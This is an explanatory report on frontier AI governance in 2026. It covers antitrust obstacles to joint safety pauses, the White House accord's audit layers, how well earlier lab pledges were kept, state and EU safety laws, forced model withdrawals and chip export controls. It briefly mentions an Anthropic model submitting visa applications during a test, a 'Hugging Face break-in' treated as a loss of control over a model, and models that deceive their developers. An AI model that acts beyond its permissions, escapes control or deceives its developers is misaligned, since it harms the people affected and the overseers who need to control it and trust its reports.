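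### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. It covers only joint action, so a company that decides on its own to delay a model doesn't break it, even if its rivals do the same. Lawyers call this parallel conduct. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company had its own reasons to stay out, and the customers had offered no facts that pointed to an agreement.

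But an agreement doesn't have to be secret or written down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all their names on it, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. The distributors went along, and the Court held that knowingly joining a plan to which the others had been invited was enough to count as an agreement.

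The AI companies' conduct falls between these cases. The executives who endorsed Amodei's idea named no speed limit, date or penalty, and OpenAI had its own reasons for canceling GPT-6.1 Astra. But courts treat conduct that would hurt a company acting alone as a sign of agreement, and AI companies have often said that slowing down alone would hurt them. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Companies in a stag hunt need conditional promises like this one, but a plaintiff can also use them as evidence.

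### Why courts are hard on output limits

Nearly every business contract restrains somebody, so courts read the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which first requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

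Some agreements are illegal per se, which means the court won't consider any justification for them. They include price fixing and most agreements to limit output, which have much the same effect. Suppose a town's bakers sell 1,000 loaves a day at $2 each, and could sell 800 at $3. If they agree to bake only 800, they take in $2,400 instead of $2,000 and use less flour, while customers pay more for less bread.

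Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause in AI development as an output limit of this kind. The companies' best hope of avoiding automatic illegality may be the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which covers restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. For example, two companies that tested each other's unreleased models could agree not to copy them. An agreement simply to develop AI more slowly doesn't support any such project, unless a court accepts joint safety research as one and believes the research requires the delay.

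### The engineers and the carmakers

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices with clients who hadn't yet chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public, which is the race-to-the-bottom argument applied to engineering. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute." The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so only Congress could make an exception for dangerous industries.

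Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and that did not persuade the Court. A professional body might have a better chance in court than a group of companies. LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes that some Supreme Court opinions have allowed the rule of reason for professional standards that would otherwise be automatically illegal.

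The courts' suspicion has some basis, since companies have been accused of using a joint program for the public good to delay safer products. In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to share research on pollution controls and license the patents to one another for free. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used the program to keep any carmaker from installing pollution controls before the others. The carmakers had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers in 1964, they found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting guilt and promised not to jointly delay pollution controls.

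If the allegations were true, the agreement prevented a race to the top, because no carmaker could gain by being first with a cleaner car. AI companies could do the same if they adopted a common safety standard and agreed, even tacitly, not to exceed it. A standard should therefore be a minimum, and each company should remain free to adopt better safeguards and advertise them.

### Legal risk by type of cooperation

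The table gives a rough ranking under American law. The details of an agreement can move it up or down.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Low | Each company decides for itself what to publish, and anyone can use it |
| Incident reporting | Low | Technical facts about a failure reveal little about prices or plans |
| Common testing standards | Low to medium | Courts usually accept open, voluntary standards, but companies can use them to shut out a rival |
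| Joint tests of unreleased models | Medium | Each company learns what its rivals may soon sell |
| Agreed release delays | High | Rivals jointly keep products from customers |
| Agreed limits on capability | High | Rivals jointly stop improving their products |

Incident reporting has a useful precedent. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Meetings on standards, which the signatories of the White House accord have promised to hold, are also fairly safe if participants discuss only technical subjects.

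Unreleased models are a harder case under antitrust law, according to a March 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. ICLE, a research center on law and economics, cites this as a sign that antitrust worries may limit joint safety work. If so, the law discourages companies from checking one another's most dangerous models before release, when a warning would be most useful.

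Felstead also compares versions of a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the problem was solved. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but none can count on the others to pause. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the plan is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still halts another's product. A formal agreement among all the companies is the riskiest, because the notices, inspections and penalties that would make a pause reliable would also prove that the companies had an agreement.

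In the stag hunt, each company gets 4 if both are careful and 3 if it chooses speed. If the expected cost of lawsuits lowers the payoff for mutual care by half a point, each company has to be about 86 percent confident that its rival will be careful before care is the better choice, up from 75 percent. If it lowers the payoff by more than 1 point, speed is better even with complete trust.

### Lawful routes and their limits

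In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The existing routes vary widely in how much protection they offer.

A Justice Department review letter is the simplest option. Companies describe a plan, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The process can be quick. In 2020, the department promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. But the department can change its mind, and a letter doesn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. General guidance has the same weakness, and companies have had little of it since the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December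 2024. The agencies have since asked for comments on replacing the guidelines. AAI (2026), a research group that supports antitrust enforcement, urged them to keep the main themes of the old guidelines and clarify the rule of reason and ancillary restraints.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If a venture also notifies the government within 90 days, private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than triple damages. These protections would suit a shared safety laboratory but not a slowdown, because the act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the members' other research.

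The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further. The government can invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defense, and companies that follow it have a defense against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no plan less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and officials must supervise the companies' meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this law in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The law might even cover an agreement to delay releases, but only if the president wanted one, and in September 2026 Trump was calling efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy."

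Congress could also exempt AI safety agreements from antitrust law, or impose the limits itself. Felstead considers a binding rule the cleanest solution, since a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Four companies that agreed to wait 90 days before using a new model for research would risk treble damages, but they could safely obey a law that required the same wait. They could also lobby for that law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government from antitrust suits since 1961. Unlike an exemption, the law would also bind companies that didn't want to cooperate.

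### European law

EU law has a similar ban, in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but allows more explicitly for an agreement's benefits. An agreement can be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the gain, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In *AI and Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield found that several proposed forms of AI cooperation could conflict with EU law, and suggested ways for companies to reduce the risk.

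An agreement that mainly protects people who don't use the product would still face difficulties. In its 2023 guidelines, which discuss environmental agreements, the European Commission counts benefits to society only if the beneficiaries substantially overlap with the product's consumers. That condition may be easier to meet for an AI disaster that endangers everyone than for harm to a small group. The Commission also punishes companies for agreeing to hold back safer technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

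### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but wouldn't have to take part in them. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said companies could start work without legislation or an exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

They are right about different things. Each company can admit outside evaluators, publish research and report incidents on its own, so Altman didn't have to wait to do those. Common limits on the rate of progress, which Amodei also wants, are the riskiest form of cooperation in the table. An informal waiver from a federal agency wouldn't have protected against *Buist*, because the plaintiffs are private citizens. That protection would have to come from Congress or from a formal agreement under a law such as the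 Defense Production Act.

Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging," an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

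Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. A company that wanted to slow down soon could sincerely ask for both, since legislation takes time. But a broad exemption without binding limits would let companies restrict whatever suited them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for holding safety talks without an exemption.

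The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous answers from antitrust experts chosen by the Chamber, a business lobby. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or review letters. One pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that, after the engineers' case, agencies could weigh safety against competition at all.

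Companies also have to consider whether the government in power supports the purpose of their agreement. In 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the first Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four carmakers over the agreement, then closed it five months later without taking action.

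## The White House accord, earlier voluntary pledges and binding law

On September 29, 2026, eleven days after the subscribers sued, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a government-approved joint safety agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" here is only President Trump's new name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to use from that day. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

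Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. It creates no legal duties.

### Four layers of control

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
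- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The first layer is better designed than many AI rules because it covers training. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

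The rest of the design resembles the way listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But financial auditors work within a system of law. They compare a company's accounts with published accounting standards, a public board inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no equivalent of these. Until the companies agree on standards, an auditor can judge only whether a company's controls work as the company designed them. A company that promised to review safety alerts within a week, and did so, could pass its audit even if a group of agents could do damage in an afternoon.

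Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors. Each company therefore chooses and presumably pays its own, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the question of who audits the auditors a "giant loophole." The problem is real, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if the government closed the loophole by requiring accreditation.

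The accord also set no deadlines when the companies signed it. It still sets no capability level at which a company must stop, no penalty, and no limit on the speed of development. So it leaves out the part of Amodei's proposal that would burden the companies most.

The six companies already followed several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Altman had promised two weeks earlier to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic had made the same commitment. The accord may do more good by raising standards at SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Meta and Nvidia.

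A public promise can have some legal force in the United States, where the FTC can sue a company for deceiving consumers. It might sue a company that announced an audit it never held, for example. But a promise about what a company "should" do is hard to break, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a control is "robust."

The signatories left open whether governments should eventually make these measures law. Basu reports that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start," while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, announced that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei was treating the pledge as an early version of a law, while Sacks was treating it as a reason why no law was needed.

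### What has happened under the accord

In October Trump appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the vice chairs. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers.

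The task force first acted in response to an accident. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility," but didn't say what the consequences would be. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that one vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. Participants at the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

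On December 3 the companies and the task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
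| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask Meta or SpaceX to name its auditor. But there is no deadline for completing the audits, and the companies will hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit. The commitment to hold the board meeting is weaker still, since each company only "will aim to" do so, in the White House's words as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI and Anthropic probably meet the auditor deadline already, through their agreements with METR and others.

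### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments at the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks, to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations on largely the same issues took effect.

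In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The seven original signatories averaged about 69 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023. Some of that gap probably exists because the commitments were written with frontier developers in mind, and several of the later companies mainly sell software built on other companies' models.

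Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 got zero. A company can guard its weights well without describing how, so a zero doesn't prove that its security was weak. But it does mean that rivals and the public had no evidence that the company had kept its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a way outsiders can verify. The accord does little about this, since its auditors report to the company's board and don't have to publish anything.

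The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were stronger on paper than the 2026 accord. The 16 signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that defined the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed. The accord has no thresholds and no promise to halt development or deployment, so its terms are weaker than what these five companies had pledged two years earlier.

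Most of the large developers published frameworks, though xAI had only a draft in February 2025. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, which it published some weeks later. Sixty British members of Parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Neither company faced a penalty. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause is also hard to reconcile with its Seoul commitments.

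The quality of the frameworks varied too. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practice from any of the 12 on each criterion would have reached only 52 percent, so even if competition had led every company to match its rivals' best practices, the industry would have remained well short of the standard. AI is a younger field than aviation and some of the criteria may not suit it, but a demanding standard is still reasonable because the companies themselves describe the possible harm as far worse than a plane crash.

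Wang and colleagues measured whether companies disclosed what they did, while Stelling and colleagues measured the quality of what companies wrote, so their percentages aren't comparable. In both studies, though, companies did better on promises that took little effort to keep or made them look good. Pledges still have some value, because employees, journalists and legislators can quote them as a standard.

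### Why a company might want a rule it wouldn't adopt alone

Suppose a precaution costs a company $1 billion. Each company that takes it reduces its own expected loss from a disaster by $800 million, and its only rival's by the same amount. A company that acts alone is $200 million worse off, even before any customers leave for a faster product. If both companies act, each pays $1 billion and avoids $1.6 billion in expected losses, for a gain of $600 million. Neither would therefore go first, but both would benefit from a law that required the precaution.

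When Anthropic endorsed California's AI safety bill, SB 53, in September 2025, it argued that without a legal requirement, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

The argument fails if the law does not cover an important competitor. If a third company outside the law could use its freedom to take $700 million of business from each of the other two, the law would leave them both $100 million worse off. This is why American companies so often mention China when they oppose regulation.

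Companies can also have less admirable reasons to want a rule. It adds no expense for a company that already meets the requirements, while competitors have to catch up. A mild law can also prevent a stricter one. In 2024, California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors every year. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two years later, the same three companies promised in the White House accord to hire outside auditors. They had also objected to other parts of SB 1047, including its liability provisions, but the contrast suggests that they mind audits less when nobody can sue them over the results.

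### What three sets of rules require

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before the accord. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, closely resembles it. The European Union's AI Act goes further. A developer can show that it complies with the act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI accepted only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

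| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **Models covered** | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 | Strictest duties above 10^25 |
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Similar, with a new state office to oversee developers | Assess and reduce serious risks, send a safety report to the EU's AI Office, usually bring in outside evaluators |
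| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a large company, the EU's maximum fine is far higher than California's, which is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. If releasing a model a day early raised that day's revenue by 1 percent, the company would gain about $1.8 million, more than California's maximum fine for one violation. The EU's maximum for a company with a full year of revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. The EU can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

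California's law allows the state attorney general to seek a fine if a company doesn't follow its own written framework. This makes a voluntary pledge binding, but it also gives lawyers a reason to make the pledge vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the safeguards were meant for models that also had long-range autonomy, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

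Events in 2026 also exposed gaps in the state laws. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, though a separate category covers models that deceive their developer in dangerous ways. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. The laws' threshold of 10^26 operations also misses some of 2026's frontier models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and will cover more of them, at least for now.

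None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. They could still slow a reckless developer indirectly, because preparing an honest safety report takes time and a bad one is embarrassing.

### Governments compete too

A government that regulates AI strictly may lose companies, investment or influence to one that doesn't. In 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The threat was probably exaggerated, since the bill would have applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. But such a warning can influence a governor who only partly believes it.

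New York's law shows how such pressure can work. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90 percent and brought the law close to California's. The changes gave companies more uniform rules, which has benefits, but the states could also have achieved this if California had copied New York.

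In Europe, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the EU has since moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Supporters had a good practical argument, because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. They also worried about Europe's competitiveness. Dozens of European business leaders, including the heads of Airbus and the AI company Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Civil rights groups replied that a delay would leave job applicants unprotected in the meantime and reward companies that hadn't prepared. Because the postponement left frontier developers' duties in place, it is stronger evidence of how governments respond to economic pressure than of a retreat on catastrophic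 risk.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's purpose as protecting innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime." But a president can't repeal state laws by order, and only Congress can override them nationwide. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarizes an administration proposal, not yet enacted as of July, for Congress to do this without creating a new regulator.

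The case for a single national law is strong in principle, because frontier models are sold everywhere and a company can't sensibly train one version for Texas and another for New York. But the complaint that state laws are inconsistent is weaker for frontier safety than for other areas of AI law, since New York has largely adopted California's rules. If Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them with only a voluntary accord, companies would lose their existing legal duties without gaining new ones.

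AI companies and their investors are spending heavily to influence who writes these laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), announced more than $100 million in funding in August 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who donated as an individual and later signed the accord for OpenAI. The group favors a single national framework, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political groups to support industry-friendly state candidates. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

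The donors to Leading the Future say that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. Anthropic says it wants voters who favor safeguards to have a voice against much richer opponents. Each donor also has a commercial interest in the outcome, and a legislator who has watched a super PAC spend millions against Bores may avoid the subject. Having money on both sides has one benefit, which is that a legislator who wants to regulate AI can find at least one large developer willing to help, although that developer will prefer the rules it can most easily follow. The tobacco industry, by contrast, was mostly united when it fought regulation.

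### The government's power over releases

The administration praised self-policing in September, but in June it had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order under which companies could let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order described the arrangement as voluntary and stated that it did not require a license. AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) traces the order to concerns about Anthropic's Mythos. The examination focuses on hacking ability, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

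Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, for general use three days earlier. Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result was a licensing system in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

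The withdrawal gives companies a reason to accept the voluntary 30-day wait. Waiting puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't wait too. But a company may prefer that to launching a model and then being forced to withdraw it, which disrupts customers who have started to build on it. OpenAI's behavior fits this explanation. A credible threat of forced withdrawal can also make rivals accept the same delay without an agreement between them, which avoids the antitrust problem.

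Speed is the best argument for leaving this power with officials. The Commerce Department acted within days, while legislators take years to define a dangerous model. By then the definition may be out of date, as California's compute threshold shows.

The argument against using export controls this way is that they are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals and contain no safety standard for companies to meet. Without a published standard, a company can't plan its precautions, and the public can't tell whether officials withdrew a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. In Anthropic's case it is hard not to suspect dislike, because the company was already fighting the government in court over military uses of its models. Officials could also go easy on a company they favored.

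The episode may also discourage companies from being candid, as heavy penalties for accidents would. Anthropic had drawn attention to its models' hacking ability by announcing in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. If the companies that publish the most alarming test results lose their products, others will learn to test or publish less. A law could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to run the same tests.

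In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not disclose how the scheme works. Each company knows what officials have asked of it but can't confirm that they have asked the same of its rivals. The government could publish its tests and apply them to everyone, which would give competing developers the assurance they need to slow down together.

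## Chip export controls: states and firms with different interests

American safety rules don't bind Chinese developers, but the United States can limit how much computing power those developers get, and it has tried to do so since October 2022 through export controls on chips. American interests in these controls are in conflict. Nvidia earns money from Chinese customers, American model developers compete with those customers, and the government has wanted both a share of the sales and a lead over China.

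### Why chips

Building a frontier model requires skilled people, data, algorithms and computing power. People can emigrate, and anyone can copy an algorithm from a published paper. The advanced chips that provide computing power are harder to get because few companies can produce them. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The US also claims legal authority over foreign-made chips produced with American technology, so it can forbid a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer.

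A company short of chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers, though better algorithms can make up part of the difference. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with half its rival's computing power would need about 5 months to match the rival's current model. With a quarter of the power it would need about 9 months, and with a tenth about 15. The rival improves in the meantime, so the gap lasts as long as the shortage does, but on these rough numbers even a severe shortage gives the leader a lead of little more than a year.

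### Four years of rules and reversals

| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License required to sell China the most powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designed the H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also covered Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries | Nvidia designed the H20, with much less processing power |
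| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world | The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | License required for the H20 | Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case, with a 25 percent tariff | Shipments began in the summer and had ended by mid-November |
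| November 2026 | License required for many foreign data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies | Beijing warned of countermeasures |

The largest reversal concerned the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The reversal followed a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the government's export control agency, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

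The government's share of the revenue has an awkward legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the government's 15 percent share of H20 revenue looked much like one. For the H200, the government taxed the chips as imports instead. They travel from TSMC in Taiwan to the United States, where they incur the 25 percent tariff, and then go on to China.

A tariff on chip sales to China would raise little money for the federal government. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. A 25 percent tariff on that amount would be $600 million, about as much as the government collects in an hour. If the sales weakened the American lead at all, revenue is a poor explanation for allowing them. A trade deal with Beijing and Nvidia's lobbying explain the decision better.

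### The rules in December 2026

The newest rule deals with rented computing power. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still use one over the internet, in a data center in Malaysia, for instance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on November 19. The main rules are now:

- Chinese companies need a license for advanced chips. Officials consider applications for the H200 individually, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.
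- A data center anywhere in the world needs a license if it uses advanced American chips to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Those already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license because of the risk of smuggling, unless the buyer is American-owned and the seller reports the sale.
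- Factories that make or package advanced chips have fewer ways to prove that a customer's design falls outside the controls.

A "significant amount" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, or 2.7 times the limit. The rule counts chips in linked data centers together, but a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That wouldn't support one large training run, though it would help with experiments and serving customers. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, so someone has to check what the rented chips are used for.

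The government was divided over the rule. The Commerce Department's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department skipped the usual public consultation before the rule took effect.

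Congress may soon make another reversal harder. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects three bills to pass by the end of the year (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026). One would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, and another would stop ASML from selling China the best machines it can still sell there. Beijing denounced the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

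### Who gains from scarcity

Nvidia's argument for selling to China is partly strategic. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate, contends that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology, as long as Americans get the newest chips first and the most of them. A Chinese developer who uses Nvidia's chips also writes software for them and doesn't fund Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. In 2025, Huang called export controls "a failure" because they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

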